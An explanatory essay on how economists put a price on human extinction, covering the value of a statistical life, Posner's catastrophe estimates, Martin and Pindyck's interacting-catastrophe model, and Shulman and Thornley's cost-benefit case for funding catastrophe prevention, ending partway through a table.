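# How economists price the risk of human extinction, from Posner to Jones

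## The value of a statistical life, and Posner's price for extinction (2004)

A government rule that cleans the air or strengthens guardrails costs money and slightly lowers many people's risk of dying. To judge whether the rule is worth its cost, officials use cost-benefit analysis, which puts both the cost and the lower risk in dollars. Economists value the lower risk using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. US agencies now use figures of roughly $11 million to $14 million.

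Since 2004 a few scholars have applied this rate to existential risk, the probability of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used it to assess the risks from asteroids and particle colliders. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, and Charles Jones later used other methods and considered other dangers, including advanced AI in Jones's case. Readers need to know what the VSL measures to judge any of their totals.

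### Where the number comes from

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the standard illustration on its page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is their willingness to pay (the most they would give up to obtain the benefit) divided by the change in risk:

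VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The $10 million in the example is the price of reducing risk, expressed per expected death prevented. EPA stresses that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and once proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" to avoid that misunderstanding.

Economists infer the value of a statistical life mostly from wages. If two jobs differ only in that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 more a year, workers who choose the riskier job accept $1,000 for that risk, which implies a value of $10 million per death. Real jobs differ in other ways, so researchers have to separate the premium for danger from the pay for skill, discomfort and location. Purchases of smoke detectors and optional car safety equipment also show how much people pay to reduce risk, and some researchers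 ask people in surveys what they would pay.

Estimates from these methods vary widely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's official figure, 21 from labor markets and five from surveys. They range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a mean of $10.7 million. All of them date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA concedes that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error and reflect outdated attitudes to risk. The agency has adjusted its official figure for inflation and income growth but, according to Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, has not updated it with new research since 1997.

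Other departments use somewhat higher values. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026).

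Two agencies changed how they use the VSL in early 2026, though neither abandoned it. In a Federal Register (2026) notice of February 24, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that had set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult figure for use in sensitivity checks, and returned to one value for all ages. It objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys and that, under the guidance, the value of a person's safety would halve on their eighteenth birthday.

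EPA went further on January 12, when it stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program recorded in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency said its earlier analyses had conveyed "a false sense of precision", which Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes. EPA's stated doubt is about how the effects of the two pollutants are modeled. Its page on the VSL, updated two weeks later, still recommends the old value.

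All this evidence concerns small private risks. EPA says its own rules change a person's yearly risk of death by at most about 1 in 1,000. It also lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among the features of a risk that may alter what people would pay to avoid it, but finds too little research to say by how much. Using the VSL to price extinction therefore means applying it well outside the range in which economists have measured it, and Martin and Pindyck later showed how the method fails when the risks are large.

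### Six hundred trillion dollars

Posner made the extension in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He was then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and a founder of the law-and-economics movement, which had more often used cost-benefit analysis to argue against regulation. He concentrated on four dangers: a large asteroid, an accident in a particle collider, abrupt climate change and an attack with an engineered pathogen. According to *The Big One*, Parson's often exasperated review of the book (2007), Posner also considered superintelligent machines but set them aside because only decades of further scientific advance could make them a real threat.

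His price for extinction takes one line. He counted the 6 billion people then alive, added another 6 billion to stand for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000:

12 billion × $50,000 = $600 trillion

The second 6 billion is arbitrary, and Shulman and Thornley later disagreed with the longtermists about how much weight unborn people deserve. Longtermists want effects on the far future to weigh heavily in today's choices. The $50,000 per life is odder. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, notes that the US government was using about $7 million at the time and that a worldwide average might have been $1.5 million. Posner accepted the usual figures for ordinary risks but cut the value about a hundredfold for probabilities of death below one in a million.

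Willingness to pay already falls in proportion to the risk. At $5 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk is worth $5 and a one-in-ten-million risk is worth 50 cents. Posner also lowered the value per life, so the smaller risk would be worth half a cent.

Posner gave three reasons, and Parson finds none of them "remotely persuasive". First, Posner observed that studies of risky choices do not cover risks this small. Parson replies that they hardly could, since the sums at stake are a few dollars or less, and that a gap in the data is no evidence that the value drops. Second, Posner noted that people tend to ignore very unlikely dangers. But they overestimate those that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, as Posner himself acknowledged a few paragraphs later. Third, he argued by analogy that since willingness to pay stops being proportional to risk when risks are large, perhaps the same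 happens when they are tiny. But the models of rational choice that predict this for large risks also imply a constant value of life for every risk below about 1 in 1,000, which counts against the analogy.

Posner had a better defense than any of these. According to Wiener, he recognized that economic theory does not support the lower figure and that the public may be wrong to disregard unlikely risks. He "supposes" $50,000 only to show that precautions are justified even at that price, since a precaution that passes the test at $50,000 also passes at a higher figure. He called $600 trillion a minimum. At $7 million each, the 6 billion people then alive would alone come to $42 quadrillion, seventy times as much.

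That defense works for one catastrophe at a time, but it does not make the prices comparable, because Posner applied the cut to some disasters and not to others. He valued a smaller asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, and the deaths of 100 million Americans in a biological attack at $700 trillion, before adding an allowance for other harms. His figures therefore put a higher price on the deaths of 100 million Americans than on human extinction.

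A finite price, even a low one, makes it possible to compare extinction risks. Wiener points out that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, every conceivable doomsday has an infinite expected loss, however improbable, so nobody can set priorities among them. He also thinks that multiplying the value of one life by any number of lives leaves something out, because losing all of humanity differs in kind from a very large number of deaths.

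### Inverse cost-benefit analysis and the asteroids

An ordinary cost-benefit test of a precaution needs the probability of the disaster, which for most of these dangers nobody knows. Posner's way around this was to run the calculation backwards, a method he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". Divide what society spends each year to avoid a disaster (E) by the loss if it happens (L), and the result is the yearly probability that the spending implies:

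implied P = E ÷ L

If the best available estimate of the probability is far higher than the implied one, society is spending too little. Parson traces the idea to a 1947 negligence case in which Judge Learned Hand ruled that a person is liable for skipping a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

Asteroids suit the method best, because astronomers can count them and geologists can date past impacts. Posner put yearly spending on the danger at about $4 million. For an extinction-level strike by a 10-kilometer object, dividing that spending by his $600 trillion price for extinction gives an implied yearly probability of about 1 in 150 million. Such objects hit the Earth every 50 to 100 million years, which is close to the implied rate, so the spending looks about right.

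Posner then considered a 2-kilometer object, which would kill an estimated 1.5 billion people and arrives about once in 250,000 years. Because that probability exceeds one in a million, he returned to a conventional $2 million per life, which put the loss at $3 quadrillion. The expected loss was therefore $12 billion a year, while the world was spending $4 million a year to prevent it. That spending would match the expected loss only if the annual probability were about 1 in 750 million, some 3,000 times lower than the real one.

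Much of the contrast between the two strikes comes from the cut in the VSL. Without the cut, the loss from the 10-kilometer strike is a hundred times larger, and spending on that danger also looks far too low. Posner also compared the threshold for the cut with the probability of the impact, although the VSL is defined on a person's own risk of dying. If a 2-kilometer strike kills a quarter of humanity once in 250,000 years, each person's yearly risk from it is 1 in a million, exactly at the threshold.

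Parson's more basic complaint is that Posner compares totals where economics calls for margins. The right level of spending is the one at which the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss, and this depends on how fast the probability falls as spending rises. Suppose it falls according to P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how responsive the risk is to money: a 1% rise in spending lowers the probability by about a percent. Choosing E to minimize the sum of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, gives

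E ÷ L = a × P

Posner's ratio equals the true probability at the best level of spending only if a is 1. If spending does little, a is small and the right budget is far below the expected loss. If no measure can lower the probability, the right budget is zero, even when the danger is extinction. A danger that a few million dollars could remove entirely would not justify spending billions, however large the expected loss.

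The reply, which Parson largely accepts, is that Posner offered the ratio only for order-of-magnitude comparisons between numbers that are far apart. This works well for the 2-kilometer asteroid. The $4 million would have been the right sum only if *a* were about 1/3,000, meaning that doubling the budget would have lowered the risk by about 0.02%. That is hard to believe, because the program could still buy telescopes to find most of the remaining objects. However, finding an asteroid does not deflect it, and Parson noted in 2007 that nobody was developing a way to deflect one.

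For climate change, the numbers are closer together and the reply fails. Posner assumed that the catastrophe would permanently reduce output by 20%, costing the United States $67 trillion at a discount rate of 3% (the yearly rate at which future benefits get less weight than present ones). Federal spending then implied a probability of 1 in 39,000 a year, but the book gives 1 in 388,000 because of an arithmetic error. Parson corrected the spending figure, moved the catastrophe a few decades into the future, and got about 1 in 10,000. That is within the range he drew from surveys of experts, so the spending might already have been about right.

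For a biological attack, Posner's $1 quadrillion loss and $2 billion of yearly spending imply a probability of 2 in a million. Parson's guess was far higher, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the verdict that society should do more looks safe. But the main proposals were limits on research and on civil liberties, and a ratio of dollar amounts does not help in weighing those.

### The Brookhaven collider

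Posner also considered whether the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began operating in 2000, should run. Some people feared that collisions between heavy nuclei could create a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the nuclei around it until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists consider each step of this scenario very unlikely or impossible. Posner assumed a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million and the same $600 trillion loss, and calculated an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years at a 3% discount rate.

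Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, a figure that, according to Wiener, he himself called a "wild guess". Over ten years that comes to about $2.1 billion, against costs of $1.7 billion, for a net benefit of $400 million. Including the risk from strangelets turns this into a net loss of $100 million.

This result is easy to reverse. The table varies Posner's inputs within the range Parson treats as defensible, keeping the cost, the ten years and the discount rate fixed. The probabilities in the middle rows are upper bounds that physicists at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European laboratory, derived from the survival of the Moon and of stars.

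| Yearly probability | Value per life | Yearly benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $250 million | $500 million | −$0.1 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $50,000 | $250 million | $10 million | +$0.4 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $5 million | $250 million | $1 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven) | $50,000 | $250 million | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
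| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | +$6 billion |

Even without the risk of strangelets, the collider would barely cover its costs if its benefits were $200 million a year instead of $250 million. Posner suspected that the true benefits were near zero. Parson concludes that people are more likely to use such a calculation to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds than to reach a decision.

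Another problem with the $500 million is that Posner got his probability by interpolating between the physicists' upper bounds, which are not estimates of the risk. The physicist Adrian Kent stresses this distinction, pointing out that the astronomical evidence is consistent with a risk of zero and that the risk is zero if current theory is correct. Posner multiplied a deliberately low price by a probability from the high end of the range, so the product is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

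But Kent also criticized the laboratories. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2002) restated their risk bounds as expected deaths. The CERN group's main bound, 1 in 50 million over ten years, allows for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious Brookhaven bound allows for 60,000. The Brookhaven group had written in a first draft that even bounds as weak as 1 in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew those words after Kent's criticism.

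Kent then derived an acceptable level of risk from the rules that protect the public from radiation. He calculated that consistency with those rules would require a probability of catastrophe no higher than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even with no value placed on future generations. With a VSL of $7 million and a population of 6 billion, a risk of that size costs only about $42 a year. Posner's collider, with a surplus of some $50 million a year before counting the risk, would pass a cost-benefit test at a probability of up to about 1 in a billion a year, roughly a million times Kent's limit.

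## Martin and Pindyck: why catastrophes cannot be priced one at a time (2015 to 2021)

Posner assessed each danger separately. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin, who works on finance at the London School of Economics, and Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, showed that this can give the wrong answer even when every number is right. The paper treats a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, and a second paper extends the method to catastrophes that kill people.

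Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits projects that are too small to change how rich a country is. A dam costs taxpayers so little that an extra dollar matters to them about as much as before. Preventing pandemics or stopping climate change could cost enough to change that. Paying for one such project leaves people poorer, which raises their marginal utility (the gain in wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption), so each dollar they spend on the next project reduces their wellbeing more. Averting one catastrophe also leaves people richer in the future than they would otherwise have been, which makes averting another less urgent. The value of each project therefore depends on which others go ahead.

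### Two catastrophes, of which one is worth averting

Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two catastrophes that are certain to strike at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today, and at the later date it will be 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. The utility function is

u(C) = C^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η)

where η is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With η = 2, utility is −1/C, so it is always negative and values closer to zero are better. Welfare is the sum of utility at the two dates. If society does nothing, welfare is

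−(1/1 + 1/0.25) = −5

Let w be the willingness to pay (WTP) to avert a catastrophe, as a share of consumption at both dates. To avert one of the two:

−(1 + 2) ÷ (1 − w) = −5, so w = 40%

To avert both:

−(1 + 1) ÷ (1 − w) = −5, so w = 60%

Each project is worth 40% of consumption when considered alone, but the pair is worth 60% and not 80%. Suppose that each costs 35%. Both pass the usual test, since 40% exceeds 35%, yet society should not carry out both:

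| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5 |
| Avert one | −3 ÷ 0.65 = −4.62 |
| Avert both | −2 ÷ (0.65 × 0.65) = −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best. While both threaten, averting one is worth 40% of consumption. Once it has been averted, averting the other is worth only a third of what people have left, less than the 35% it costs. Martin and Pindyck call the remaining catastrophe a "background risk". It lowers future consumption and so raises the marginal utility of whatever a project would save.

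In the example, the second project takes 35% of the consumption left after the first. If each project took 35% of the original consumption instead, paying for both would leave people with 30% of it, and welfare would be −6.67, worse than doing nothing.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, catastrophes of several types arrive at random and can recur, and each arrival permanently lowers consumption by a random share. Society can eliminate a type by paying a permanent tax on consumption, τ. To compare projects, Martin and Pindyck convert WTP and cost into units of utility:

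B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The benefits of a set of projects then add up, while the costs compound, because each tax takes a share of what the others have left. The best set is the one that maximizes

(1 + B1 + B2 + …) ÷ [(1 + K1) × (1 + K2) × …]

If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if

B2 ÷ K2 > 1 + B1

The usual test would require only that B2 ÷ K2 exceed 1. Suppose that η is 3, that people would pay 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20% to avert the second, and that averting the second costs 10% of consumption. Then B2 ÷ K2 is about 2.4 and the hurdle is 6.25. The second project fails, although people would pay twice its cost if it were the only project under consideration.

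The hurdle for the second project is higher because averting the first catastrophe removes background risk. Martin and Pindyck instead attribute the higher hurdle to the consumption people have already given up. But the hurdle depends on the first project's benefit, B1, and not on its cost, K1, so it would be just as high if the first catastrophe had disappeared at no cost. When each project costs a share of remaining consumption, being poorer raises the second project's utility cost and utility benefit in the same proportion. Being poorer has a separate effect only when costs are fixed amounts, as in the version of the example where paying for both projects leaves 30%.

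Averting the worst catastrophe first and then working down the list can also fail. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with η = 2, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. The formula gives 1.33 for averting only the first, 1.37 for all three, and 1.41 for only the second and third, so a planner who began with the first would miss the best choice. In general, a planner has to compare every possible combination.

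Small disasters also interact if there are enough of them. If averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%, society should avert only 17 of them when risk aversion (η) is 2 and only six when it is 4, however many there are. At η = 1 the interaction disappears and the usual cost-benefit test works. When η is very high, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

The model also covers policies that lower the chance of a catastrophe without eliminating it, as most real policies do. Halving a catastrophe's frequency yields half of B, but the WTP for halving it is more than half the WTP for eliminating it, because the first part of a sacrifice hurts least.

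### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to seven dangers. AI is not among them, and they set aside nuclear war and asteroids. The table gives their inputs and results.

| Catastrophe | Average frequency | Average fall in consumption | Cost to avert | WTP, η = 2 | Avert? | WTP, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | Every 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
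| Climate | Every 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | Every 25 years | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | Every 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | Every 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | Every 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | Every 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

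All seven pass the usual test at both levels of risk aversion, but society should avert only five at η = 2 and four at η = 4. Climate becomes one of those worth averting at η = 4 because it is rare and severe, and higher risk aversion gives severe losses more weight. At η = 4, the seven separate WTPs add up to 91% of consumption, while the WTP to avert all seven together is 44%.

Martin and Pindyck call their inputs "speculative and largely illustrative". They had data for floods, storms and earthquakes. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged a forecast of about 50% over ten years with others of around 5%, and they assumed that bioterrorism was equally likely. Their 2% figure for the cost of preventing a mega-virus is a guess, because they knew of no estimate.

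On these numbers, the interaction between catastrophes also matters less than the verdicts on which ones to avert suggest. Averting all seven is worse than the best choice by the equivalent of about 1% of consumption at η = 2 and 2% at η = 4, while the best choice at η = 2 is better than doing nothing by about 28%. An error in the estimated frequency of pandemics could easily matter more than the interaction does.

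The method is also hard to use. Any catastrophe left out of the analysis is a background risk for those included, so adding AI could change whether averting storms is worthwhile. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that accounting for every possible disaster may be prohibitively difficult, and asks whether governments would have to consider even the most outlandish ones before acting on any.

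### Turning deaths into lost consumption

A model of lost consumption cannot handle death directly. With η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so treating the dead as people who consume nothing would make a single death infinitely bad. Setting the utility of the dead at zero would make death an improvement, because the living have negative utility in this model. Some economists, including Robert Hall and Charles Jones in 2007, add a constant to the utility function to make life better than death. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck used the VSL instead.

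The drafts of that paper, Martin and Pindyck (2019) and Martin and Pindyck (2020), set out the method. Let u(C) be a person's utility from lifetime consumption C, and let v(C) be the value of the same resources once that person has died and others have received them. When the risk of death is close to zero,

VSL = [u(C) − v(C)] ÷ u′(C)

where u′(C) is marginal utility. This is the loss from dying, converted from utility into dollars. Now write the VSL as s times lifetime consumption. Studies put s between 3 and 10, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. Putting s × C in place of the VSL gives

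v(C) = u(C) × [1 + s(η − 1)]

With s = 7 and η = 2, utility u(C) is −1/C, and death multiplies it by eight. The loss is the same as if the person had lived on an eighth of their usual consumption.

If a catastrophe kills a share φ of the population, and usual consumption is 1, average utility falls by sφ. The equivalent drop in consumption, D, is the cut that would cause the same loss if everyone survived and shared it equally:

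(1 − D)^(1−η) = 1 + sφ(η − 1)

D = 1 − [sφ(η − 1) + 1]^(1/(1−η))

If 5% of people die, roughly the share killed by the 1918 influenza, D is 1 − 1/1.35, or 26%. At η = 4, D is 21%.

Martin and Pindyck used this conversion to estimate the WTP to eliminate pandemics. In their low-risk case, a pandemic arrives every 50 years and kills 4% of the population, on average. In the high-risk case, pandemics arrive twice as often and economic slumps do more damage. With s = 7 and η = 3, the WTP is a permanent annual loss of about 10% of consumption in the low-risk case and 18% in the high-risk case. About a third of each figure comes from the background risk of slumps. When some catastrophes kill people, the rule that benefits add no longer holds, so a planner has to calculate welfare separately for each policy.

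Even without the background risk, the low-risk WTP was around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. WTP is the most that prevention is worth, and Martin and Pindyck cite studies estimating that greatly reducing pandemic risk would cost far less than that. Their conclusion that the country spends too little also holds if the VSL is much lower, since the WTP is still 4% to 9% of consumption with s at 2 or 3.

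### The formula at extinction

Martin and Pindyck model pandemics that leave most people alive and do not apply the formula to extinction. Extrapolating it to φ = 1 gives the last row of this table. Every row uses s = 7.

| Share killed | Equivalent drop, η = 2 | Equivalent drop, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 100% | 88% | 64% |

At η = 2, the death of everyone is as bad as everyone living on an eighth of their usual consumption. For Americans, who consumed about $41,000 each in 2017, that is roughly $5,100 a year. Many people in poor countries live on less, and few would say that living on so little is as bad as human extinction. At η = 4, the equivalent is living on 36% of usual consumption, so extinction appears less bad when society is more risk-averse. This happens because the VSL fixes the loss from a death, while higher risk aversion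 makes any given cut in consumption more painful, so a smaller cut matches that loss.

Part of the formula's justification also fails for extinction, because Martin and Pindyck interpret v(C) as the value of a dead person's wealth to heirs or other recipients, and extinction would leave no one to receive it.

Another problem, which Martin and Pindyck stress, is that the VSL is valid only for small risks. They write that people might pay much more to escape certain death, but they also cite Hugonnier and colleagues (2018), who estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million but a WTP to avoid certain death of only $447,000. A person's wealth caps the second figure but not the first.

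The same limit applies to a whole country. With s = 7, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the roughly $800 trillion that Martin and Pindyck give as the present value of US output over the next 40 years. They concede that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives.

They defend using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for pandemics because each person's own risk stays small. In the low-risk case it is about 1 in 1,250 a year, close to the limit of 1 in 1,000 that EPA gives for the effects of its own rules. The same defense applies to a small probability of extinction. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, each person faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is well inside the range that wage studies measure, and people could afford the sum they would pay to remove it. The $3,000 trillion figure is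 a problem only when pricing certain extinction.

### Should simultaneous deaths count for more?

We can't tell from small individual risks whether it matters that everyone would die together. In Martin and Pindyck's model it doesn't matter, because each death subtracts the same amount of utility. A 1% chance of losing everyone is therefore exactly as bad as the certain loss of 1% of the population.

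Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a society catastrophe neutral if it cares only about the expected number of deaths. For the same expected number, a catastrophe-averse society would prefer the deaths spread out, and a catastrophe-accepting one would prefer them bunched together. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

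Martin and Pindyck illustrate the choice with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected death toll of 200. Sunstein would give the first problem priority, because losing two thirds of the US population would damage society far more than a million separate losses of 200 people.

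Most people who have answered survey questions of this kind disagree. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. The answers are hypothetical and sensitive to wording, and most of the questions involve fewer than 1,000 people, so they are weak evidence about extinction.

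There are also moral reasons for acceptance. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together, because splitting up leaves each member's risk unchanged but makes it more likely that some will mourn the others. Flying together also means that nobody dies while the others live. By that standard, extinction is the fairest catastrophe, since it leaves no survivors to grieve or be envied. This suggests that the standard omits whatever makes extinction especially bad.

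By contrast, Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner's book also contains an estimate for extinction in 2100 that uses $28 million per life, a figure he inflated to reflect the horror of the event. For 12 billion people this comes to $336 quadrillion, 560 times his $600 trillion estimate. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether people are catastrophe averse, or whether they should be.

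## Shulman and Thornley against longtermist pricing (2023)

Martin and Pindyck measured a catastrophe by its effect on people alive when it strikes. Longtermists think this leaves out most of the loss, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, since the remaining 1% could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

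The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), put numbers on this. Assume that a good life has the same value whenever someone lives it, and that two such lives are worth twice as much as one. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future could hold

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

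Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, then saves 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom calls this the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Including them raises the total to at least 10^52 lives, and one could argue that even the tiniest cut in risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

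*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares how many lives a given sum saves when spent on malaria nets and on asteroid detection. Nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid wider than 10 kilometers would lower the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 300 billion. With an expected 10^24 future people, that would save about 300,000 lives per $100. The result depends almost entirely on the number of future lives, for which Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios from 10^14 to 10^45. At 10^14, the asteroid survey costs about $3.6 million per life saved, some 900 times as much as the nets.

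These sums also assume that avoiding extinction now secures the rest of the future. The philosopher David Thorstad opens his series on inflated estimates, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, with Bostrom's figure. To last a billion years, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. Thorstad calculates that even a 1-in-100-million chance of doing so requires the risk of extinction to fall below about 2 in a million per century, a result the charity evaluator SoGive repeats in *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the existential risk in the coming century at one in six. If it stayed there, people who got through this century could expect only about five more. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 50 billion future people, about six times the number now alive, and the longtermist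 price would be only a few times the price based on living people. Longtermists can answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall to almost nothing, which would restore the enormous values but make them depend on a forecast about the distant future.

### What a government would have to pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley note that many people reject the longtermist argument's premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They do not try to refute the argument. Their main complaint is that it "overshoots", because a government that followed it would impose extreme costs on living people for minute reductions in risk.

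The two kinds of pricing give very different values for the asteroid survey. At $10 million per life, its 1-in-300-billion cut in extinction risk is worth about $11,000 to all Americans together, but the survey costs $1.2 billion. A longtermist who expects 10^24 future people would still consider it a bargain. At the survey's cost per unit of risk reduction, lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10,000 (one basis point) would cost $36 quadrillion, about 360 years of world output. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) repeats a similar calculation, in which valuing every present and future life at $50,000 justifies spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defense.

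Shulman and Thornley write that governments following such a policy could pay researchers large salaries to avoid technologies that carry even a very small risk. They could also build underground colonies whose permanent residents would train to restart civilization. To pay for this, they would raise taxes on consumption and cut spending on Social Security, medical care and parks. Cautious regulation would also delay cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it, because most voters would withdraw their support.

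Shulman and Thornley also warn against a hybrid method, in which an advocate counts future people when calculating a project's cost per life saved, then asks a government to fund it because that cost is below the usual VSL. They cite a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny as an example, and say that a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most citizens would accept. But Matheny also did the calculation without future people. RealClearScience quotes him as saying that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. That is close to the $12 billion a year of expected losses that Posner's figures imply for a 2-kilometer asteroid.

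### The case from living Americans

Shulman and Thornley then make the case for more spending with standard cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities mostly from Ord. Over the next 100 years, these are 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives

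1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this risk is 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

These estimates are Ord's own judgments. He got the 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, though they cite others of similar size, including a median answer of 5% in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. An error in these estimates matters less than it might seem, because a policy's benefit depends on how much it lowers the risk, and the total risk only limits the possible reduction.

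The policy is a ten-year package that Shulman and Thornley price at $319.6 billion and round up to $400 billion. It consists of:

- $176.4 billion for vaccines, protective equipment and other defenses against pandemics, based on President Biden's budget request for 2023
- $122.4 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would search wastewater and waterways for new pathogens
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention
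- up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance

They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. They use the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's 2021 range and a 7% discount rate, and suppose that the government pays everything at the start while the benefit arrives only at the end:

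0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

Less cautious assumptions give much higher ratios of benefit to cost:

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit ÷ $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point reduction, VSL of $7 million, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
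| 0.5-point reduction, VSL of $7 million, 7% discount rate | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5-point reduction, VSL of $11.8 million, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

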